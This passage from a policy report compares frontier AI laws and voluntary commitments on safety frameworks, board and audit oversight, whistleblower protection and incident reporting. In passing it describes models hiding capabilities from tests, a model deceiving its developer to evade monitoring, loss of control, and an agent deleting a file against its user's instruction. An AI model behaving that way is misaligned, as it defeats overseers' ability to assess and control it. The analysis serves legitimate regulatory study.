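A company can also loosen its framework after publishing it. Under SB 53 it needs nobody's permission and has 30 days after the change to publish the new version. A company might therefore try to raise a threshold, release a model the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later. This would arguably be illegal, because a company must comply with the framework it has published, so the old version may bind it until it posts the new one. SB 53 does not settle the point, but legislators could settle it by making changes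 take effect only on publication.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The early versions defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic also pledged to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

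Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a chapter of safety recommendations for the whole industry. For its own work, the company sets goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and writes Risk Reports, which outside reviewers may examine.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change, which Williams and Freund discuss in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first was a collective action problem. If a careful company pauses alone, less careful rivals can continue and take the lead, so the pause may not make the world safer. The second was a perverse incentive. If admitting that a model has reached a threshold forces the company to accept expensive safeguards or a pause, its staff have a reason to conclude that the model has not reached it.

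Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had argued for the change, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He acknowledged that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

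The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to proceed when it would be dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the RSP an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. Karnofsky and the commenter could both be right, since the document allowed revision but some employees evidently spoke as if it did not.

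Anthropic's argument about competition is a reasonable objection to promises that one company makes alone, but a much weaker objection to a law, which could require every developer to pause under the same conditions. The argument about incentives also applies to legal thresholds. If a test result triggers burdensome duties, the company that runs the test has a reason to want a low result. Outside evaluators can reduce this problem, as can a rule that counts an uncertain result as crossing the threshold, like the one in the example above.

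SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic made the change. The RSP began as a voluntary policy, and SB 53 allows a company to publish a separate document as its legal framework. Even if the pledge had been in that framework, SB 53 would have allowed Anthropic to remove it by publishing the new text with a justification. Anthropic explained the change publicly anyway, so the law would have added little unless Anthropic had kept the pledge in its framework and broken it.

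The law also gives companies a reason to keep ambitious pledges out of the binding framework. A developer can put its stronger promises in a separate voluntary policy, which it can break without violating the duty to follow its framework. SB 53 still prohibits materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. A company therefore could not legally claim to be following a voluntary policy when it was not, though it could openly abandon the policy.

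Companies often revise these documents, and some revisions make them stricter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. According to Anthropic's change log, in version 3.2, released in April, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to approve the outside reviewers of Risk Reports. Earlier that month, Anthropic had replaced one goal in the Roadmap with more detailed ones because it had met the original. Anthropic chose its own commitments in both cases, and in the Roadmap case it also judged for itself whether it had met the original goal.

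### Minimum contents

One remedy is for a regulator to decide what every framework must contain. FRONTIER would require the Under Secretary to issue regulations within 180 days of enactment that set minimum requirements for each of the nine subjects, and to review the regulations every year. The first frameworks would be due a year after enactment, so companies would have about six months to adapt to the rules.

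A regulation could prevent loosely written risk thresholds by requiring companies to test models with the filters off, count an uncertain result as crossing the threshold, and test again after a substantial modification. It could also require each framework to name the results that would stop a release. Companies could still choose their own methods, but none would gain from writing a vaguer framework than its rivals.

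It is less clear whether the Under Secretary could also set the thresholds. The phrase "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" is broad, but the item on thresholds in the U.S. House of Representatives text refers to those "utilized by such developer", which suggests the company picks them. The section that mandates a framework also does not require the framework to meet the regulations, and its penalty clause covers only violations of "this section". A company might therefore argue that it owes no penalty for ignoring the regulations. Congress could prevent that argument by adding a cross-reference.

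New York's regulator has a narrower power. The office that administers RAISE may adopt rules to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements, including requiring companies to send it their frameworks. It could probably define what "in detail" means, but the provision contains no mention of setting a level of safety. SB 53's section on frameworks grants no such rulemaking power.

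If the law sets minimum contents for a framework, companies may do only the minimum, and officials need technical staff to keep the rules up to date. Even a company that names sensible thresholds, tests its models well and reports the results honestly could still decide to accept a high risk of catastrophe. To prevent that, the law needs a *substantive standard*, a rule about how much risk is acceptable.

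### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

FRONTIER contains such a standard, though it applies only to very large developers, the bill's top tier. An independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government, would assess whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

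The usual way to make such a comparison is to multiply the size of each outcome by its probability. Suppose a model is certain to bring $20 billion in benefits. The only catastrophe it might cause is an epidemic that kills a million people. If the assessor counts each death as a loss of $10 million, the epidemic would cost $10 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as

probability × $10 trillion < $20 billion,

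which means that the probability must be below 0.002, or 1 in 500. The table compares this test with an invented rule that forbids any model with more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing such an epidemic.

| Probability of the epidemic | Expected loss | Benefits outweigh risk? | Within the 1 in 5,000 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | Yes | No |
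| 1 in 500 | $20 billion | Equal | No |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | No | No |

Nobody knows which row a real model belongs in. An assessor might estimate how many people would try to cause an epidemic and how much the model raises each person's chance of success. Suppose it raises that chance from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. If 10 people try during the model's life, the model adds a risk of about 1 in 11,000 and easily passes the benefits test. If 1,000 people try, the added risk is about 1 in 110, and it fails. Laboratory tests can't show how many people would try. They can help estimate the chance of success, but extrapolating from a harmless microbe to a real epidemic is still a guess.

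The result is even more sensitive when the catastrophe is human extinction. Eight billion deaths at $10 million each would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so a model with $20 billion in benefits would pass only if the probability of extinction were below 1 in 4 million. No existing test could distinguish that probability from 1 in 40,000. An assessor who also counted the loss of future generations would require an even lower probability.

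The bill also does not specify how the calculation should compare deaths with money, or whether benefits to the company's shareholders count as much as benefits to patients. Nor does it specify whether an assessor should count all of a model's benefits or only those that a safer, existing model could not provide. Each organization that applies for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find them adequate. Two licensed organizations could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

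The standard is also weaker than its wording suggests, because the bill does not directly forbid a company from releasing a model that fails the test. The company must respond in writing to the corrective actions the organization recommends, and the Under Secretary's regulations must specify when corrective action is mandatory. Large developers below the top tier would be exempt from the standard and would have to follow only their own frameworks, which must include the minimum contents.

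### A fixed limit on risk

A law could instead set an absolute limit that stays the same however useful the model is, as in the last column of the table. The benefits test allows a more valuable model to be more dangerous. If the model in the example were expected to produce $2 trillion in benefits, the test would allow any chance of the epidemic below 1 in 5. Many people would reject that tradeoff, especially since those who died might not be the ones who received the benefits.

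The benefits test has an advantage when a model could save lives. Suppose a medical model would prevent 10,000 deaths but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the epidemic. Its expected death toll is 1,000, so releasing it would save lives on average, but the fixed limit would forbid it. A supporter of the limit could reply that an epidemic does harm beyond the deaths it causes, and that the company could usually add safeguards and release the model later.

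A limit for each model can also let the total risk grow as the number of models increases. If 20 models each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 2%. FRONTIER's test has the same problem, because it weighs the benefits and risks of one model at a time. A regulator could instead set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among the models, though deciding each company's share would be contentious.

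A fixed limit depends on the same uncertain probability as the benefits test, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. When evidence is weak, a release is delayed if the company must show that its model is below the limit, but goes ahead if the government must show that the model is above it. FRONTIER's definition requires mitigation adequate to "ensure" that benefits outweigh risk, which arguably places the burden on the company. But the words "anticipated benefits" allow the company to count speculative gains.

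Neither the state laws nor FRONTIER sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. It might be more practical to limit things that evaluators can measure. In the biological example, a regulator could forbid the release of any model that crosses the threshold unless testers defeat its safeguards in fewer than 1% of attempts. Experts would still have to judge how that figure relates to the chance of an epidemic. But the regulator would make that judgement in public and for every company, so a developer could not relax the figure when a competitor was about to release a better model.

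## Boards, responsible officers and protected employees

A safety framework restrains a company only if somebody inside has the authority to enforce it and learns of problems in time. Most of the laws and bills let the company choose that person. Banks and listed companies already use several arrangements that a law could require of AI developers. These differ mainly in who holds the authority and whom that person reports to.

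### Who can hold the power

The board of directors sets a company's strategy, oversees its risks and can dismiss the chief executive, but it often lacks information. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that non-executive directors work part-time and rely on reports from executives, who may tell the directors what they want to hear.

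A board can assign the subject to a *risk committee*, a small group of directors who follow it closely. The committee has only the powers that the board or the company's constitution grants it.

The *chief risk officer* is the most senior executive in charge of managing risk. This officer leads a *central risk function*, a team that covers every kind of risk across the company, so that a danger does not go unmanaged because two departments each assumed the other was handling it. The chief risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the risk committee. If the officer reported only to the chief executive, the chief executive could keep bad news from the directors.

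A law can also require a company to name one senior officer responsible for carrying out the safety framework, such as the chief risk officer or the head of research. A head of research has more control over the models than a chief risk officer, but also more reason to release them quickly.

*Internal audit* is a team, independent of the executives, that checks whether the company's risk management works. It reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are.

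| Post or body | Main task | Reports to | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | Oversees how executives manage risk | Full board | A veto only if the board or constitution grants one |
| Named senior officer | Carries out the safety framework | Usually the chief executive | Depends on the post |
| Chief risk officer | Measures risk and challenges other executives | Chief executive and risk committee | Usually advises |
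| Central risk function | Helps and checks the research and product teams | Chief risk officer | Advises |
| Internal audit | Checks whether the other controls work | Audit committee of the board | None; it reports what it finds |

### The three lines of defence

Many companies divide this work using the *three lines of defence*, a model published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the model to AI developers.

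The first line is the people who build and sell the products, and they manage the risks that their own work creates. At an AI company, these would be the research leads and product managers, with a chief technology officer or chief scientist at the top. The second line is the risk, legal and compliance teams, who supply expertise that researchers lack and challenge the researchers' conclusions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two. Only the first two lines belong to management.

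Regulators promoted the model after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation used it. A 2021 survey of audit chiefs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland found that 88% of organisations and 96% of financial institutions used it. In 2022, Schuett found no sign that the large technology companies had adopted it, though they had internal audit teams that dealt mostly with business risks. Smaller AI laboratories usually had no such team.

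### A release decision in an invented company

A hypothetical company plans to release a coding agent on 1 June. Its safety framework has a threshold for hacking, which a model crosses if it breaks into more than 10 of 50 simulated company networks without help. The company must then monitor all customer traffic for signs of an attack.

The research team runs the test in April. The model breaks into 7 of the 50 networks, or 14%, and the chief scientist recommends releasing it without monitoring.

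The risk team then reads the test report and notices that the researchers stopped each attempt after an hour, although customers will be able to run the agent for a whole day. The chief risk officer asks them to repeat the test with 24 hours per attempt, and the model now breaks into 13 networks, or 26%. The research team builds a monitoring system, and the chief risk officer tells the chief executive and the risk committee that the company has met its framework.

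Internal audit staff interview the engineers and send harmless imitation attacks through each of the company's services. They do not repeat the hacking test or vote on the release. The monitor catches the attacks in the chat application and the main programming interface but misses those sent through a bulk-processing service, which carries 30% of the traffic. The chief risk officer reported honestly, but her team had relied on the engineers' description of the system. On 25 May the head of internal audit reports the gap to the audit committee without asking the chief executive to approve the wording.

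The chief executive still wants to release the agent on 1 June and extend the monitoring in July, because a rival is about to launch a similar product. If the committee has a veto, it can hold back the agent or allow the release without the bulk service. If it can only oversee and advise, it has to take the dispute to the full board, which can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Dismissal is a drastic response to a month's gap in monitoring, so the directors may well let the release go ahead.

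### The case for internal audit

Schuett argues that frontier developers need an internal audit team, mainly because it could find flaws in their risk management, give the board a more accurate picture and receive reports from worried employees.

Model tests can mislead in several ways. A developer may never test for some dangerous capability, or its laboratory tests may not reflect how customers will use the model. The people who run the tests often built the model and want to release it. Most tests measure only a model's behaviour, so they would be unreliable for a model that could recognise a test and hide what it can do. Auditors could ask how the company chose its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and question convenient interpretations. They could also check whether staff follow the safety framework in practice or comply only on paper to avoid an expensive pause.

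Schuett cites OpenAI's board as an example of a badly informed board. In November 2023 its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information. After protests from staff and the public, he returned and some of the directors resigned. Schuett concedes that nobody can tell whether internal audit would have changed anything. But the directors had to make a very consequential decision without a source of information they trusted, which is the problem internal audit is meant to solve.

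In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write that an internal audit team could examine a company's models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or its governance. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest, because users keep finding new ways around safeguards. Audits of governance are cheaper and stay valid longer.

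Major models appear roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would catch only about one release in three. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest auditing different subjects on different schedules, with quick extra reviews when needed.

A company must also decide how much its auditors may see. Access to code, logs and test results lets them check claims for themselves, but each extra person with access could leak or steal information. One solution is to employ a head of internal audit who hires outside specialists and gives each only the information their task requires. Full outsourcing looks more independent but exposes more secrets to outsiders.

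Internal audit slows decisions, and executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent of them. Few people know both auditing and frontier AI, so a developer would have to train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing.

Critics of the three-lines model say that staff who profit from taking risks may still take too many, and that the risk team may see only what the product team chooses to show it. They also say that when several groups are in charge of safety, each may rely on the others.

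There is little evidence on how well any of this works. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three-lines model reduces risk. Internal audit by itself has somewhat more support. In a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited business units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. The sample is small, though, and an audit might make managers feel safer without reducing the risk. The evidence is too weak to justify writing one model into law in detail. A simpler rule requiring somebody independent of the executives to check the safeguards and report to the board would fix the flaw in the invented company with little added burden.

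### What the laws require

SB 53 requires much less. A large developer must describe in its framework its approach to "internal governance practices" that ensure it carries out the framework. The act does not require a risk committee, a responsible officer or internal audit. A company could probably satisfy the requirement by writing that its chief scientist is in charge of testing, safeguards and compliance.

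The EU Code of Practice is more specific, requiring a company that signs its safety chapter to allocate responsibility for systemic risk and document who has it. The Code divides this responsibility into overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the process is adequate. These four parts correspond closely to the board and the three lines of defence. According to Gomez and colleagues, the company must also report the results of its assessments to the board or an equivalent body, but can choose how to organise the assurance and whether to use its own staff for it.

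The federal FRONTIER bill has much the same internal governance provision as SB 53, but it adds an outside check. The yearly compliance audit must assess in detail the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for the framework. The auditor would presumably ask whether the responsible officer can see test results, has enough staff and can delay a release.

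However, the U.S. House of Representatives text never directly requires a company to designate such an officer. If a company named nobody, its auditor would have to report the weakness, but the company could argue that it had broken no rule. The yearly registration requires three named contacts, but the main contact's only stated responsibility is to receive inquiries. Congress could close the gap by adding the officer's appointment to the list of framework requirements.

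The independent verification organization must also assess whether a very large developer's governance is adequate and recommend corrections. That might lead a developer to set up a risk committee, even though the bill does not mention one.

### The White House Accord

The American document with the clearest role for the board is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement whose formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company promised four layers of control:

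- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack into systems.
- **An internal team.** The company empowers a team to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- **An outside assessment.** An independent auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
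- **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

This resembles the three lines of defence, except that the Accord does not specify whether the internal team that checks the controls must be independent of the executives. A safety team that reports to the head of research would seem to qualify. The committee hears directly from the internal team and the outside auditor, so directors would not have to rely only on the chief executive's word. The committee's duty to "ensure" that the company fixes problems suggests some authority over the executives, but the Accord gives it no express power to stop a release.

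The Accord is not law, though Trump called it morally binding. Its text says it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into laws or regulations. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

A voluntary promise can still have legal effects. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the Accord's flexibility and mentions the argument that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could punish a company that breaks its public commitments. The commission can act against deceptive business practices, and it could fairly easily show that a company had never set up the committee. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder,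 because the Accord does not define the word. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also sets no common method of testing, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

Those meetings carry a legal risk, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A statute that imposed the same safety standards on every company would reduce the need for private agreements.

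| Text | Board | Responsible officer | Internal checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Receives employees' reports at least quarterly | No requirement | Company describes its governance practices |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Board or equivalent body receives the results of risk assessments | Company allocates and documents responsibility | Somebody must provide assurance; internal audit is one option |
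| FRONTIER | No requirement | Outside auditor assesses designation and powers | Outside auditor assesses internal controls |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Independent committee | No requirement | Internal team checks the controls |

### Whom the directors serve

A board committee can be well informed and still accept too much risk. In an ordinary American company, directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and courts rarely overturn a business decision that directors made honestly and with reasonable care. A board may therefore delay releasing a model for safety reasons if it thinks the delay serves the company in the long run, or release the model if it judges the risk worth taking.

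The interests of shareholders and the public partly overlap. Schuett notes that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration, so a rushed release can cost shareholders money too. The overlap is smallest for catastrophes, because most of the loss would fall on people outside the company.

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, also requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most important risks. If they ignore those risks entirely, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf. Accident victims cannot sue for a breach of this duty, and a board that receives regular safety reports will usually have met the duty even if it then makes a bad decision.

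Some developers, including Anthropic, are *public-benefit corporations*, businesses whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This form protects directors who put safety ahead of profit but does not require them to, because the law does not specify how much weight each interest should get. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance these interests.

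Control over who sits on the board therefore matters more. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove some of the company's directors. OpenAI's business became a public-benefit corporation in October 2025, but the nonprofit that set it up still controls it. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. On questions of safety, directors of the business must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

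OpenAI's committee thus has a veto, which the invented company's committee might lack. Its members must still be willing to use it, and the events of 2023 showed how hard it can be for a nonprofit board to act against a popular chief executive when employees and investors object.

Founder control creates a similar difficulty in companies with an ordinary structure. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through shares with extra voting rights, although he owns a much smaller part of the company. Such a founder may decline to re-elect a director who resists. The "independent" committee promised in the Accord may therefore be less independent at such a company, particularly since the founder could also change the committee's powers.

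FRONTIER would require a large, privately held developer to give officials a list of everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded developer would have to list only owners of 50% or more. If "interest" in the bill means a share of the company's value, a founder with most of the votes but few of the shares would not appear. The bill could instead require companies to list everyone who can appoint or remove a majority of the directors.

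Legislators could strengthen the committees without changing a company's legal form. They might require most members to have no financial tie to the founder, and give the committee a veto over any model that crosses a capability threshold. It would also help if only the committee could dismiss the chief risk officer or the head of internal audit. Each rule would also make directors more cautious about useful models, so a veto limited to the most dangerous capabilities seems easier to defend than a general one.

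### Employees who report dangers

All these bodies depend on information from staff. In the invented company, internal audit found the unmonitored service by testing, but an engineer might have known about it for weeks and kept quiet for fear of losing her job. Schuett suggests internal audit as a contact for such employees, because it is independent of management but can keep sensitive details inside the company.

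SB 53 separately protects "covered employees", meaning those whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who built the monitor would probably qualify, but a colleague in billing who noticed the gap probably would not. The definition does not mention outside contractors, who often test models for developers.

The act protects a report if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not to journalists.

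The engineer has a good case under the second ground, because the framework requires the developer to monitor all traffic and a developer must follow its framework. If the framework had required only "appropriate monitoring", she would have to rely on the first ground and show reasonable cause to believe that the gap created a specific and substantial danger. A vague framework therefore makes it harder for staff to report violations. The billing employee could fall back on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but it helps less when the dangerous conduct is legal.

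Every frontier developer must not retaliate against covered employees for making protected reports or use contracts that stop them from doing so. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. Anonymity may be hard to preserve in a small safety team, where only two or three people might know about a particular flaw.

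An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue. The court can order temporary relief, such as stopping a dismissal while the case continues, and can award lawyers' fees if the employee wins. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. This rule helps employees considerably, because companies rarely write down that they dismissed somebody for reporting a danger.

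According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the House discussion draft of June 2026 protected both employees and independent contractors of AI companies, whether or not they worked on safety. Its remedies were more generous: reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal costs. But it protected only lawful reports of violations of federal AI law, so the draft would not have protected a contractor who reported a serious danger that broke no federal rule.

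These protections seem to have been dropped when the draft was split up. FRONTIER's section on transparency and reporting, which contains the main duties of frontier developers, does not ban retaliation. It does require the Under Secretary to set up a confidential channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. An employee could presumably use it, but the Under Secretary must review every report from a developer and only "may" review one from the public. The channel covers incidents that have already happened, such as theft of model weights or loss of control, so the engineer's report of an unmonitored service would not qualify until somebody exploited the gap and caused a catastrophe.

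Congress could restore the draft's protections for employees and contractors and extend them to reports of serious danger, as California does. The sponsors could also let staff report directly to the auditor or verification organization, which would otherwise depend largely on what executives choose to show it.

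## Reports to the public and to government, including incident reports

A company's directors may know that a model is dangerous when officials and the public do not. Some employees will disclose such a danger, but legislators do not want to rely on them to do so. The frontier laws therefore require developers to publish a report with each new model, send officials confidential summaries about models they use internally, and report serious incidents by a deadline.

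### Transparency reports

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a *transparency report* on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A smaller developer's report has to include only basic information, none of it about catastrophic risk. According to AGORA's copy of the act, this information is the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, the developer's web address and a way to contact the company.

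A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took under its safety framework. It can put these summaries in a *system card*, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

SB 53 does not specify how detailed a summary must be. The invented company that tested amateurs on a laboratory procedure could publish both groups' scores, the number of volunteers and the range of uncertainty, or it could write only that the model "remained within our limits for biological risk". The second summary would probably comply, although no reader could check it. The act encourages but does not require companies to match or exceed the industry's best practice in these reports.

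The federal FRONTIER bill requires the same contents in every developer's report, whatever the developer's size. These include information on each risk assessment made under the developer's safety framework, and its results. The bill doesn't require small developers to have a framework, so they could leave those items blank. The U.S. House of Representatives text also requires a machine-readable format, which would let outsiders use software to compare many reports. A developer that supplies a model under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons may delay publishing the report until a wider release if it sends the report to the Under Secretary immediately.

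Under both texts, a company may publish the report and release the model at the same time, so outside researchers get no chance to object beforehand. This matters most for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall. Legislators could require publication two weeks before release, but rivals would then learn when a product was coming.

### Summaries of internal use

Transparency reports do not cover models used only inside the company, so large developers must also send the government confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. SB 53 and FRONTIER both set a three-month interval but allow another reasonable schedule. In California the company chooses the alternative schedule and notifies the state's Office of Emergency Services in writing, while under FRONTIER the Under Secretary would have to agree to it.

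SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of these risks, so a company that made none in a given quarter would seem to have nothing to send. Companies also decide how often to make an assessment. FRONTIER requires a summary of "an assessment" each time, which implies that the company must have made one.

The three months between summaries is also long enough for a company to finish training a model, give thousands of copies access to the company's computers, and replace it with a better one. Requiring a summary before a model's first extensive internal use would give officials earlier notice.

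Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page quotes companies' duty to send the office quarterly summaries. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The provisions on these summaries do not expressly allow the office to demand the underlying test results. If a summary is vague, an official can ask for more, but the company may decline.

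### Registration

FRONTIER would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Under Secretary. The statement would give the company's names, offices, three contacts and main owners. The company would have to renew it every year, or sooner if it transfers ownership of a frontier model or if the information changes materially. Fees from developers would pay for the register.

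Officials need such a register because they cannot easily observe how much computing power a company has used. Without it, they might not know about a laboratory that has private investors and no product. The register depends on companies to identify themselves, so it will not reveal a laboratory that decides to stay hidden. But if officials later find that laboratory, they can easily prove that it failed to register.

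The Under Secretary must publish a list of the registered developers without their contact details. The bill does not settle whether the owners' names would also be public. SB 53 has no register.

### Redactions and false statements

Developers may redact transparency reports on the same grounds as safety frameworks. FRONTIER also lets them redact information to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms". A company could reasonably cite this ground to hide how its filter for dangerous questions works, since attackers could use that information. It might also try to hide how often the filter fails, although that figure would help attackers much less and the public much more.

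SB 53 allows only "necessary" redactions, but the company decides which ones are necessary and does not have to show the state the full text. Under FRONTIER, the Under Secretary would receive the full text and could see whether a company had removed a secret or an embarrassing result. The Under Secretary could also set standards for the justifications that companies publish.

California's SB 53 has a broader ban on false statements than FRONTIER. It applies wherever a company makes the statement, while FRONTIER's ban covers only statements in transparency reports that the company knows are inaccurate or convey a false impression. A chief executive who told a conference that every model had passed its tests, knowing that one had failed, might violate SB 53 but not this part of FRONTIER. FRONTIER has the same good-faith exception as SB 53. General federal law already makes it a crime to lie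 to the government, and this would probably cover lies in the confidential summaries and incident reports.

### Which events count as incidents

SB 53 and FRONTIER call the events that a developer must report *critical safety incidents*. Both list four kinds of event, but California's SB 53 counts two of them only if they cause physical harm.

| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to model weights | Only if death or bodily injury results | Always |
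| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Always | Always |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk; not in a test designed to elicit such deception | Same as SB 53 |

Under SB 53's injury requirement, if a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, the developer need not report anything until the theft leads to someone's death or injury, even if it learns of the theft the same day. By then the thieves may have had the model for a year. If they use it in secret, the developer may never learn that anyone was hurt.

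Both texts exclude some tests from the fourth category because developers study deception by provoking models into it. Without the exclusion, a company that ran a thousand such tests might have to file a thousand reports. The words "designed to elicit" limit the exclusion to tests of deception. If a model deceives its developer during a test of something else, the deception still falls within the definition if the other conditions hold.

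Neither text defines "loss of control". The phrase could cover only a model that nobody can shut down, or it could also include a coding agent that deletes a file after its user told it not to. FRONTIER has no injury requirement to exclude trivial cases, so the phrase's meaning would largely determine how many reports companies file.

### When the clock starts and when the report is due

Under California's SB 53, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, while under FRONTIER it starts when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The federal wording makes delay harder to justify. A company in California could argue that it discovers an incident only once it is sure. Under FRONTIER, a company whose engineers have found the evidence cannot gain time by waiting for its lawyers to agree on what it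 means.

The EU Code of Practice sets different reporting deadlines for different kinds of harm. Kodama and Chen give the European and New York deadlines in the table.

| Text | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
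| FRONTIER | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

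California's 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. If thieves steal a model's weights and announce that they will attack a hospital tomorrow, the theft does not qualify because nobody has been hurt yet. The developer therefore does not have to report it, although a warning would be most useful at that point. FRONTIER avoids this problem because it counts the theft itself as an incident.

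The federal bill has a smaller flaw. It requires companies to report the most urgent incidents to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours, and to inform the Under Secretary of incidents within 72 hours "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule. A company could read this exception as excusing it from telling the Under Secretary about the most urgent incidents. Congress presumably wants both reports and could state that in the bill.

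### What a report contains and what happens to it

A Californian report needs little more than a paragraph. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more, but does not have to. FRONTIER would require similar information and let the Under Secretary demand more by regulation.

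According to Kodama and Chen, the EU Code requires a fuller investigation. The developer must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must trace the chain of events and the root cause, and describe what the developer has done or recommends doing to correct it. Developers must also tell deployers and users how to report incidents.

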